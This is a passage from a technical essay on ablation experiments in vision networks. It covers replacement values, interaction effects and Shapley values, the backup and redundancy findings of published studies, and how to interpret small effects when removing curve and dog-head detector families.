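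The difference can be large. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's output with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling. Much of the damage under those other three methods was therefore spoofing. The gap between zero and the optimal constant may be smaller for ReLU units in an image classifier, since zero already means "not detected".

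The optimal constant can hide the damage from an ablation if a researcher fits it on only one group of images. On pictures of left-facing dogs, the best constant for a left-facing dog unit is a high value, the same signal the unit gives when it detects a left-facing dog. Replacing the unit with that constant does almost no damage, even if the unit is essential. The mean has the same problem. Researchers should calculate both from the full mixture of images, even when they measure the damage on one group. They should also use images prepared in the same way as the test images. In the MambaVision study, reusing means from 224-pixel images on 384-pixel ones hid an effect of 0.23 points.

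For mirrored families, the researcher can also flip the photograph, record the unit's map, flip the map back and insert it into the original run. The left-facing unit then behaves as if the same dog faced right against the same background. This replacement depends on the image, and Li and Janson warn that such replacements may leave some of the information in place.

Zero has no special meaning in many networks, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments on language models, replacing activations with their mean instead of zero. Testing both is a sensible minimum. A researcher comparing single and joint removals should also use the same replacement value for a unit throughout. Otherwise, the effect of changing the value could be mistaken for an interaction between units.

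Removing a unit gradually also helps. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that replacing an activation with zero, the mean or a resampled value removes a different and uncontrolled amount of the signal in each case. In four language models, they moved a key neuron step by step from its value on a true statement towards its value on a matching false one. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed roughly in a straight line, and most of these had been opposing the neuron all along rather than switching on when it disappeared. In an image classifier, a researcher could multiply a unit's activation by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 and measure the activation of its suspected backup at each step. A steady rise would point to suppression that was already present. A sudden start is harder to interpret, because a ReLU can hold a suppressed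 unit at zero until enough of the suppression has gone.

### What to record, and for which images

Accuracy can stay nearly the same when the scores change a lot, so the simplest approach is to save the scores for all 1,000 categories on every image. These scores take up about 200 megabytes per run for 50,000 images, and the researcher can compute any other measure from them later. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) records the correct category's score and probability, its margin over other categories, and whether the predicted category changed.

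These measures can disagree. Removing one block of MambaVision lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct category. The researchers attribute disagreements like this to a change in the network's confidence. Multiplying all 1,000 scores by the same positive number doesn't change the rank of the correct category, so the rank shows whether the evidence changed or only the confidence. Casper and colleagues count how many predicted labels stay the same, which is a stricter test than accuracy. If an ablation causes 500 new errors and corrects 500 old ones, accuracy stays the same but at least 1,000 predicted labels change.

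Scores can also show what the network lost, while accuracy records only whether its answer was right. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined objects from two categories, such as a sports car and a loafer, with the pair as the correct answer. After they disabled the units for sports cars, the network spread its probability about evenly over all the answers that included a loafer.

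Rajaram and colleagues also sorted the images by whether the answer included the object, and measured accuracy on each group separately. Disabling the right units lowered accuracy on the first group and slightly raised it on the second, because the network stopped giving some wrong answers. Disabling random units had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that removing filters from the VGG-19 network improved accuracy on some categories. In an overall average, such gains and losses offset each other.

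For a feature family, it is best to sort images by the property that distinguishes the family's members. Class labels are too coarse, since "Siberian husky" includes dogs facing both ways. For the dog-head pathways, the researcher can add a mirrored copy of every photograph, so that each dog appears once in each direction and the two groups differ in nothing else. For a curve detector, the researcher can group images along its tuning curve: those with a curve near its preferred orientation, those with a curve midway between that orientation and a neighbouring detector's, and those with curves only at other angles.

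The researcher should choose these groups before looking at the damage. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per category, so a 10-point drop in one category's accuracy is a net loss of only five correctly classified images, and among 1,000 categories a few will drop that far by luck. Without a forecast, the researcher can pick the worst-hit groups using half of the images and measure the damage on the other half.

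### Two networks with the same total damage

Let D(A) be the drop in accuracy when the researcher removes unit or pathway A. The interaction effect of A and B is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

We can also write the interaction as [D(A and B) − D(A)] − D(B), which is how much more B matters once A is gone. It is positive if B is a backup for A and zero if A and B handle different images. It is negative when their individual losses overlap, as with the tiny and larger circle detectors in the earlier example, where the client's losses give 9 − 6 − 5 = −2.

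In a hypothetical example, two networks classify images of dogs, half facing left and half facing right. Both networks are right 90% of the time, and both fall to 60% when their two dog-head pathways are removed. In the first network, each pathway can compensate for the loss of the other, while in the second, each pathway handles only the dogs facing one direction.

| Removed | Backups: left-facing images | Backups: right-facing images | Backups: all | Division: left-facing images | Division: right-facing images | Division: all |
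|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Left pathway | 86% | 90% | 88% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Right pathway | 90% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With backups, I = 30 − 2 − 2 = 26 points. With division of cases, I = 30 − 15 − 15 = 0. The reason is clear when the images are sorted by which way the dog faces. In the network with backups, removing the left pathway lowers accuracy on left-facing dogs by only 4 points, because the right pathway still classifies most of them correctly. In the network that divides the cases, removing the left pathway lowers accuracy on those dogs as much as removing both pathways would.

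Suppose the dogs make up a tenth of a larger test set, and the removals do not affect the other images. Removing one pathway then lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in the first network and 1.5 in the second, and both drops could look small. The interactions, 2.6 and 0, still separate the two cases, but noise becomes a concern. A drop of 0.2 points on 50,000 images is a net loss of 100 correct classifications. If the removal caused 200 new errors and corrected 100 old ones, the standard error of that net loss is about √300, or 17 images, so the drop is real. But with 45 pairs to test, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.

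As in the husky example, accuracy can show an interaction where the scores show none. Accuracy also cannot fall much below chance, which lowers the interaction when each removal alone is very damaging. For these reasons, I is worth calculating for the scores as well.

For larger groups, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the joint damage equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more units. For three units that means three pair interactions and one threefold interaction:

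I(A, B, C) = D(A, B and C) − D(A and B) − D(A and C) − D(B and C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

In the earlier example, any one of the three copies is enough. The six possible removals of one or two copies therefore do no damage, and the three-way interaction equals the full damage from removing all three.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured interactions in GPT-2 small, using each head's effect on how strongly the model favoured the correct name over the wrong one. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after they removed the main heads, an interaction of 0.26. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like the main ones had interactions of at most 0.02, so removing the main heads barely changed their effects. Similar behaviour did not reliably predict which heads would compensate, which is a reason not to infer backups in a vision network from matching tuning curves.

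### Shapley values and the cost of testing subsets

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a network, it is the damage a unit's removal adds, averaged over all the orders in which a researcher could remove the units. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the filters of convolutional networks, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. If V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S remain, the value of unit i among n units is

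φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|. Two units that are interchangeable in every set get equal values, and a unit that never makes a difference gets zero.

Two pathways can go in only two orders. In the network with backups, removing the left pathway costs 2 points if it goes first and 28 if it goes second, from 88% to 60%. The average is 15. In the network with division of cases it costs 15 either way. Both pathways therefore get 15 points in both networks. This is fairer to the backups than the single-removal damage of 2 points, and the values add up to the family's full 30. But they can't tell the two networks apart. For two units, the formula simplifies to

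φ(A) = D(A) + ½ I(A, B)

which gives 2 + 13 in one case and 15 + 0 in the other.

Sorting the images by the direction the dog faces reveals the difference between the two networks. On left-facing dogs alone, the left and right pathways get Shapley values of 17 and 13 points in the network with backups, and 30 and 0 in the network without them. Averaging over both directions brings every value back to 15. The Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values, so the researcher can calculate separate values for each group of images without extra computation.

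The exact calculation requires measuring performance for every subset, and ten curve detectors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. The MambaVision study reports two minutes per run for 50,000 images on one graphics card. At that speed, ten detectors would take 34 hours, compared with about two hours for the basic schedule, and the 30 curve-related units in mixed3b would take about 4,000 years. Finding the largest set of units that the network can do without is no easier. Casper and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

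Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. They draw a random order of all 17,216 filters in a network called Inception-v3, remove the filters one at a time and record how much damage each adds. Averaged over many orders, this gives an unbiased estimate. Two shortcuts then save about a factor of ten each:

- Once performance falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining filters in that order as adding nothing.
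- They keep sampling only the filters that might or might not belong to the top 100, judging by the current margins of error.

The second shortcut treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. The shortcut is good at finding the few most important filters, which is what Ghorbani and Zou wanted.

It is less suited to finding backups. Suppose accuracy collapses once a random tenth of the filters has been removed. Two particular filters are both in that tenth in only about 1% of removal orders, compared with 18% for exactly one of them. The sampling therefore almost never measures the effect of removing both from a working network. For a known family, I would calculate the values over the family alone and leave the rest of the network intact.

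Later methods extend the idea or reduce the computation it needs. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also samples random orders, but for outputs with many dimensions instead of one overall score. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses Ghorbani and Zou's sampling to find which units matter most in networks that learn a series of tasks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) avoids sampling by using Deep SHAP, which approximates ReLU and pooling steps with linear ones and computes all the values in a single backward pass. All three still give each unit its own value, so none replaces removing units jointly as a test for backups. Conditional co-ablation comes closer to that test because its score combines every interaction between a candidate and the removed set without measuring each one separately.

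### Removing more than the family

Ablating a large group of units can overstate a feature's importance, because removing a polysemantic unit also removes its other features. For example, unit 4e:55 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a researcher removes it along with a family of cat-face detectors, accuracy may fall because the network now misclassifies cars. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) show that a polysemantic unit's functions can be separate inside the network. They traced the connections behind such units and found different, sparser subnetworks for the different kinds of images that activate them.

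Measuring images without the family's feature is a first check on whether an ablation's effect is specific to that feature. In a hypothetical case where ablating a group causes a 20-point drop on pictures with cat faces and a 12-point drop on pictures without them, only about 8 points are specific to cat faces. Interactions need the same check, because two curve detectors might both carry a weak signal about cars and compensate for each other only on that signal. This would produce a positive interaction unrelated to curves.

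Cutting only the connections between chosen units in one layer and chosen units in the next can avoid some of the problem. Rajaram and colleagues do this by zeroing the first group, running the next layer, and then restoring the original activations of every unit there that is outside the second group. A polysemantic unit therefore still affects all the other units it feeds into. The restored units also cannot change in response to the removal, so this method measures the direct connection and excludes any backup among them.

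A sparse autoencoder allows the researcher to subtract a feature and leave the units in place. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), h is an image encoder's activations at one layer, g is the rest of the encoder and aᵢ is the part of h that the autoencoder attributes to feature i. The effect of the ablation is

δᵢ = g(h − aᵢ) − g(h)

Subtracting autoencoder features could remove the cat-face part of 4e:55's activity and keep the car part. But the result depends on the autoencoder, and one trained from a different random start may divide the activity differently. The paper therefore pairs each feature with its closest match in a second autoencoder and compares the effects of removing each. If subtracting the curve features hurts performance much less than removing the curve units, the units may have other functions, or the autoencoder may have missed part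 of the curve signal. Testing whether the drawn curves still activate the circle detectors after subtracting the features would help show which explanation is right.

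## What ablation experiments on vision networks have found

Most published experiments remove either one unit or a large set of units that do not form a family. Few remove single units, pairs and whole families in turn. The results still put some limits on how well one copy can compensate for the loss of another.

### Removing one detector of a mirrored pair

The most direct result comes from Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, which reports that removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck causes the network to misclassify animals facing right. The network also has a mirrored, left-facing pathway, but it did not make up for the loss on those images.

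The slides cover this result in only two lines, as an example of editing a circuit to check an explanation of it. They don't give the number of images, the share the network got wrong, or the method of removal. They also don't give results for left-facing animals, so it is unclear whether the damage was limited to one direction.

Olah's description gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the left-facing detector backs up the right-facing one. Suppose the network classifies 90 of 100 right-facing animals correctly when intact, and 50 with both detectors removed. If it still classifies 85 correctly with only the right-facing detector removed, the left-facing detector is a good backup that fails on a few images. If it classifies 50 correctly, the left-facing detector provides no backup.

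The detector's position in the pathway also matters. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explains that an earlier detector for a right-facing dog head feeds the head-and-neck detector. Removing the earlier unit as well might do less damage, because it could release the left-facing pathway from suppression.

A backup could also be elsewhere in the network. According to the 2020 slides, the researchers understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. Dog-head units are in the middle layers, where more units were still unexplained.

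### Removing one unit and measuring each category

In 2018, two studies of single-unit removal seemed to disagree about whether units that respond to one kind of thing are important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* measured how strongly a unit prefers one category with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite category and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on huskies and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

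The study then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others.

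*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that removing a single unit had little effect on overall accuracy but could sharply lower accuracy on individual categories. In an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 of the conv5 layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

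Removing other units also mainly hurt a few categories. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered the waterfall category's score by 50 points and also hurt fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mainly affected ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A few categories improved slightly after a removal, but they had no obvious connection to what the unit detected.

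The two studies are compatible because a small average loss can include large losses in a few categories. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 equally common categories means the category losses add up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. The published accuracies are rounded, so that share is approximate. Removing a less selective unit may lower accuracy slightly in many categories, and so lower the average more.

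Removing unit 115, the bed unit, lowered the network's accuracy on bedrooms, so the unit has no complete backup, but the results don't show how much partial backup it has. The network still recognised many bedrooms without it, perhaps because a second unit detects beds, or because other units detect curtains and bedside lamps. Testing the network on images with the bed painted out would help to separate these explanations, since a second bed detector could not respond to those images either.

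### Removing many units at once

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* also removed units in groups. For each scene category, the researchers took out conv5 units one at a time, at each step choosing the unit whose removal reduced the category's accuracy most. On average, the category's accuracy fell by 28% after five removals and by more than 40% after ten. Removing random units made a negligible difference. For some categories, accuracy fell to very low levels after 10 to 15 removals.

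Like conditional co-ablation, this procedure can reveal backup detectors. Removing a second bed detector could have little effect at first, but do more damage than removing any other remaining unit once unit 115 was gone. The average losses don't show how often this happened.

The groups are also not feature families. The ten units most important for bedrooms might detect beds, pillows, windows and wallpaper, which are different evidence for the same answer. If the researchers chose the units and measured the damage on the same images, the measured damage is somewhat too high, since some units will have looked important by chance.

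*On the importance of single directions* removed more and more units, in random order, until accuracy fell to chance. In the two convolutional networks, it removed units only from the last three layers. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could fit only by memorising the training images, usually lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removal better than the five that did worst.

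Random removal is a poor way to study families, however, because it rarely removes a whole family before most of the layer is gone. If a researcher removed a random half of mixed3b's 480 units, the chance of removing all ten curve detectors would be less than 1 in 1,000.

The same study discusses how training might create backups. A network trained with dropout could protect itself by copying the same information into several units. But it would only be under pressure to make as many copies as it needed for the fraction of units that dropout switches off. As an illustration, suppose every piece of information has three copies and a random removal has to hit all three to destroy it:

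| Units removed | Information lost |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 34.3% |

Such a network would cope well with 30% dropout and then deteriorate quickly.

To test the idea, the researchers trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Removing units reduced training accuracy only slightly until the fraction removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so dropout was not the main source of their robustness.

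The sudden drop in the memorising networks' accuracy fits the copying explanation, but accuracy alone can't show that the surviving units were copies. The explanation also doesn't easily apply to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which were trained without dropout.

Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard range during training, withstood the random removal of units consistently better than those trained without it. Their units were also less selective, which suggests that information about each category was spread over more units. A network that spreads information this way can keep working after losing a unit, even if no unit has a copy.

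### Whether wider networks have more spare units

If networks make copies when they have room for them, wider networks should have more units they can do without. Casper and colleagues tested this by training networks with between a quarter and four times the usual number of units per layer. The networks included ResNet18 and Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, AlexNets and ResNet56s trained on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks. Inception-v3 was too large to train with every layer at two or four times its usual width, so for those sizes they widened only one layer.

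To count prunable units, they removed random units until 20% of the predicted labels had changed. They did this three times for each network and kept the highest count. They counted redundant units with their PCA test. For both kinds, they calculated a gain, the factor by which the count grows when the width doubles. A gain above 2 means the count grows faster than the width.

The gain stayed above 2 in every case except redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56s trained on random labels. Accuracy on new images did not fall as the networks became wider.

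Even when the gain is above 2, many of the extra units can be non-prunable. Suppose a layer grows from 100 units to 200 with a gain of 2.2. If 50 units were prunable at first, 110 are prunable afterwards, and the number of other units rises from 50 to 90. If only 10 were prunable at first, 22 are prunable afterwards, and the number of other units rises from 90 to 178, so most of the new units are not prunable. Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-prunable and non-redundant units kept growing, but more slowly.

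Different starting weights gave AlexNets similar accuracy but different kinds of spare unit, with some networks developing more prunable units and others more redundant ones. Dropout, weight decay and altered copies of the training images had only modest effects. Among networks that memorised random labels, wider ones also developed more spare units, so having many of them does not show that a network has learned anything general.

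The prunability test is lenient in two ways. Its 20% tolerance allows 2,000 labels to change among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. It also removes randomly scattered points in a detector's map instead of whole channels. Neighbouring points often respond to part of the same pattern, so the next layer probably still receives much of the signal. Removing the same share of whole channels could do more damage.

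In 2024, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, approached the question through individual weights. They trained networks of different widths, then repeatedly set the smallest 2% of weights in each layer to zero, without any retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The share of weights left at that point was:

| Network | 0.1× width | 0.5× | 1× | 2× | 5× |
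|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 70.6% | 50.7% | 43.3% | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, trained with Adam | 77.8% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | – |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, trained with Adagrad | 55.8% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 29.5% | – |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | – |

A fully connected network at five times the usual width needed 32.2% of its weights. It would have needed only 6.0% if it had contained the same working core as a narrow network, plus spare weights. The core grew from about 115,000 weights in the narrow network to about 622,000 in the wide one, even though the smaller core was enough for the task.

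Schoots and colleagues removed the smallest weights, wherever they were, while Casper and colleagues removed random units along with all their weights. Their results therefore need not conflict, even though the share of spare weights in the residual networks hardly changed with width. In the fully connected networks, both studies found a change in the same direction. Doubling the usual width multiplied the number of prunable weights by 2.4 and the total number by 2.2.

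Both studies found that wider networks use many of their extra units, so it is risky to assume that extra units are idle copies. Neither study checked whether the spare units detected the same things as the units that remained, so their results don't show how many were rotated, mirrored or duplicated detectors.

### Circuits found by automated searches

A group ablation is only as good as the list of units to remove. Rajaram and colleagues developed an automated way to make the list, starting from a few example images. For a unit m in one layer and a unit n in the next, they calculate

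score(m, n) = |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

and average it over the images. Here a_m is the activation of m, and the second factor is how much the size of n's activation changes when a_m changes slightly. The score is high when m is active and n is sensitive to it. The search starts with the highest-scoring units in each layer, then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing units until the selection stops changing.

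They ran this on InceptionV1 with 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and selected five units in each of mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The 15 units included all four in the car circuit that the Circuits researchers had found by hand: the detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in mixed4b and the car detector in mixed4c. The other 11 also responded selectively to features of cars. Removing only the four known units would therefore leave many other car-related units in place.

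Rajaram and colleagues tested the selection by replacing the signals along its connections with those from a picture of bananas and measuring how much the network's output changed on pictures of sports cars. The output changed more than it did for units chosen by the size of their weights, by their direct effect on the car categories, or at random. The search therefore found influential units, but determining whether the 11 additional units are backups for the known four would require removing each set separately and then both together.

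The choice of units mattered even more in the network retrained on pairs of objects. Removing units with large weights barely affected accuracy, much like removing random ones. Removing the most active units had a clear effect, and removing the units found by the search had a much greater one. A researcher who chose units by weight alone could easily have concluded that the network did not depend on the object detectors. As the group of units removed for tabby cats grew, the probability of the correct answer declined gradually, which suggests that many units each contributed some of the evidence.

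The largest effect came from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Writing in an image can mislead it, so it may classify a red traffic light as green if the picture contains the words "green traffic light". Rajaram and colleagues used 50 images to find units that respond to writing, then removed the signals passing through them. Cutting 6% of the connections in one layer raised accuracy on misleading pictures from 3% to 87%.

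On most pictures, any text detectors outside the group were clearly too weak to keep causing errors. But the method again held every unit outside the group at its original activation, so the experiment can't rule out a backup that becomes more active when the group is ablated.

Two studies from 2025 looked for the connections that are enough to recognise a category, rather than those whose removal prevents recognition. Both extended the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues, which keeps only the connections needed to reproduce a chosen unit's activations. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, applied it to each of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, removing the connections that contributed least to that category's score. They then compared the pruned network's score for the category with the full network's scores for the other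 999 to check whether the correct category still scored highest.

With an average of 45.3% of its connections removed, the network scored an average of 47.5% on 30 new images per category, compared with 52.3% when intact. Most pairs of categories had very similar circuits, but some had largely separate ones.

The group's other report, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), gives a far more extreme figure. The median category needed only 5.0% of AlexNet's connections to reach 85% of its original accuracy. With 13.3% of the connections left, the median category did almost twice as well as in the intact network. The researchers suggest that the full network contains competing pathways that suppress one another, and that pruning removes some of this interference.

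The difference may come partly from how the two reports measure accuracy. Andrade and Konkle subtract false alarms, which are pictures of other things that the network assigns to the category. The abstract with the 5.0% figure mentions no such correction. If pruning left the husky unit with a very high score on every picture, the network would label every picture a husky. Its uncorrected accuracy on huskies would be 100%, but its corrected score would be zero. Until someone applies both measures to the same circuits, the corrected result is the safer one to use.

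Neither figure is a count of backups, because an extracted circuit may drop connections for different reasons. If either of two copies of a detector is enough to recognise the category, the circuit may keep one and drop the other. It may also drop connections that never helped with that category. One way to tell these cases apart would be to remove the extracted circuit and check whether the remaining connections can still recognise the category. If they can, the network has a second way to reach the same answer.

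### Replacing the curve detectors

The Circuits researchers took a different approach with curves and built a set of detectors by hand. Olah's 2020 slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, ending in curve detectors. The researchers worked out the weights from their explanation of the circuit instead of copying them from InceptionV1. The result has around 50,000 weights, but a fairly short set of rules describes them because the detectors are rotated versions of one another.

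In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared curve detectors whose weights they had set by hand with those the network had learned, using drawn curves. The two sets responded similarly across a range of orientations and radii. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood how the network detects curves, since a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working detectors.

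Drawn curves are an easy test, though. The hand-written detectors work less well on colour and texture, which nearly every photograph contains. Similar responses to drawings also don't show how much the rest of the network depends on the curve detectors. To measure that, a researcher would have to remove the natural detectors, record the loss in accuracy, and then insert the hand-written ones.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that accuracy falls from 70% to 66% without the curve family and recovers to 69% with the replacements. The replacements restore three of the four lost points, so most of the damage came from losing a signal that the hand-written rules can reproduce. The remaining point could reflect the replacements' weakness with textures, or something else that the natural detectors do. If accuracy stayed at 70% throughout, we would learn very little about the quality of the replacements,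 because the network would not need either set to classify those images equally well.

*Curve Detectors* mentions editing circuits to ablate units among the techniques the project produced, but it reports no accuracy for InceptionV1 without its curve family. Anyone measuring this would have to specify whether the family includes the double curve units in mixed3b. In the next block, some units that look like curve detectors respond to objects instead. One of them, 4a:406, detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so removing it would also test how the network recognises them.

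Neither *Curve Detectors*, Olah's slides, nor Rajaram and colleagues compare removing one family member with removing the whole family on the same images. The 2018 studies measured both single and group removals, but their groups were random or contained the most important units for a category. Comparing single and whole-family removals for the ten curve detectors would take only about two hours of computing.

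## Deciding what a small ablation effect means

Suppose a researcher removes one curve detector from mixed3b, uses suitable controls, and sees accuracy fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Curves may be unimportant to the classifier, or few of the test images may need this detector. Another curve detector may be a backup. If the researcher has also tried removing the whole family, they may have missed some members. The network may also recognise the same objects by a different cue, such as texture. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each would lead to different results in further tests.

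### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The images are rare | The damage is large on the few images where the removed unit responded strongly |
| A backup is active | The damage on those images is small, but grows sharply when the researcher also removes another detector of the same feature |
| The family list is incomplete | With the whole listed family gone, client units still respond to drawings of the feature |
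| A different cue is enough | Clients stop responding to the drawings and accuracy holds, but it falls on images that lack the other cue |
| The feature is unimportant | Clients stop responding to the drawings, and accuracy holds even on images that lack the other cues |

Rarity is a sensible first check because it needs no new ablations. The researcher sorts the saved scores by how strongly the removed unit responded to each image. The share of positions where a unit fires is a poor guide to rarity. *Curve Detectors* gives a share of roughly 10% for curve units, or about 78 of mixed3b's 784 positions in an average image. Most photographs probably contain some weak responses, so only strong responses can identify the images that need the detector.

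If the damage is small on those images too, the next step is to remove the rest of the family and apply the interaction test. If accuracy still barely moves, the researcher can show the altered network some drawn curves and record the response of a client, such as a circle detector. The drawings contain no fur or background, so a client that still responds must be getting evidence of the curve from the remaining units.

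Removing many units can still leave close copies of them in the model. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) trained a classifier on filters modelled on cells in the brain's primary visual cortex, then removed the filters that the classifier had used most consistently over 100 training runs. These numbered between 406 and 1,686, depending on how strict the criterion was. Performance fell only a little, which the study attributes to redundancy among the remaining filters. But it chose which filters to remove by their weights in the classifier, so others with nearly the same orientation and scale may have stayed in the model.

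If the clients stop responding and accuracy holds, the network can classify these images without curves. Texture is the obvious alternative cue. Many claims that convolutional networks prefer texture come from pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network that follows the texture in such a picture may still use shape when texture is missing. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by suppressing shape, texture and colour separately. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This makes it less likely that a small effect means curves are unimportant, although they studied shape in general, not curve detectors. They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for remote sensing relied more on texture.

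The researcher can therefore repeat the group ablation on photographs with the texture smoothed away. Smoothing itself lowers accuracy, so the researcher has to compare the ablated network with the intact one on the same smoothed images. Suppose removing the curve family lowers accuracy from 70% to 69.5% on ordinary photographs and from 50% to 35% on smoothed ones. This would mean that the network can use curves, but has enough other evidence on most ordinary photographs.

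### Whether to measure the member or the family

Researchers can agree on all these measurements and still disagree about what "importance" refers to. On one view, a small effect correctly shows that the network barely needs the removed unit, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network barely needs to detect curves. On the other view, the whole family is a single feature and each unit is a fragment of it, so removing one unit measures the wrong thing.

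Fel and colleagues give the most direct support for treating the family as one feature, since they argue that the separate curve units and autoencoder features are fragments of one continuous structure. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, which studies a language model, recommends that when training has spread a feature over many units, researchers remove the feature's direction from all of them at once, because otherwise they will systematically understate its importance. The paper still treats a single unit's activity as good evidence that the network is using the feature at that moment.

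Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, accept both descriptions. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can predict the line break. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, with usually two features active at a time, and the researchers compare them to curve detectors. The same information lies along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, which captures 95% of the variance in the average activations for different counts. Removing the main dimensions of this representation had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features may share such a subspace, in which case removing it would overstate the family's importance. They consider this less of a risk here because the character count is active almost everywhere.

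The two views give different answers when a family has gaps or unequal members. Take a made-up family that should cover ten orientations. Eight have their own unit, and the other two fall in gaps, where mixed units carry the signal. Losing the curve signal costs 0.1 points of accuracy at nine of the orientations and 1 point at the tenth, which has its own unit and which many categories depend on. If the losses simply add up, the results are:

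| What the researcher removes | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any of seven ordinary units | 0.1 points |
| The unit for the tenth orientation | 1.0 points |
| All eight units | 1.7 points |
| The curve signal at every orientation | 1.9 points |

Testing each unit gives eight correct results and identifies the one unit whose deletion would cause a large loss, but it misses the two orientations that have no dedicated unit. Testing the whole feature includes those orientations but doesn't show that a single orientation accounts for more than half of the loss. A researcher who removes the eight units and reports 1.7 points as the importance of curves has measured only the part of the feature that has dedicated units.

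Real families of feature detectors have irregularities. Olah and colleagues caution that one member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, so treating the family as exactly equivariant can leave gaps in the explanation. Ablating a single unit is useful to someone who wants to shrink the network, but testing the claim that the classifier does not use curves requires removing the curve signal wherever it occurs.

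### When either of two causes is enough

Backups raise a problem that philosophers of causation call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and either one alone would have shattered it. In a test that removes one cause at a time, neither rock makes a difference, because the other still shatters the bottle.

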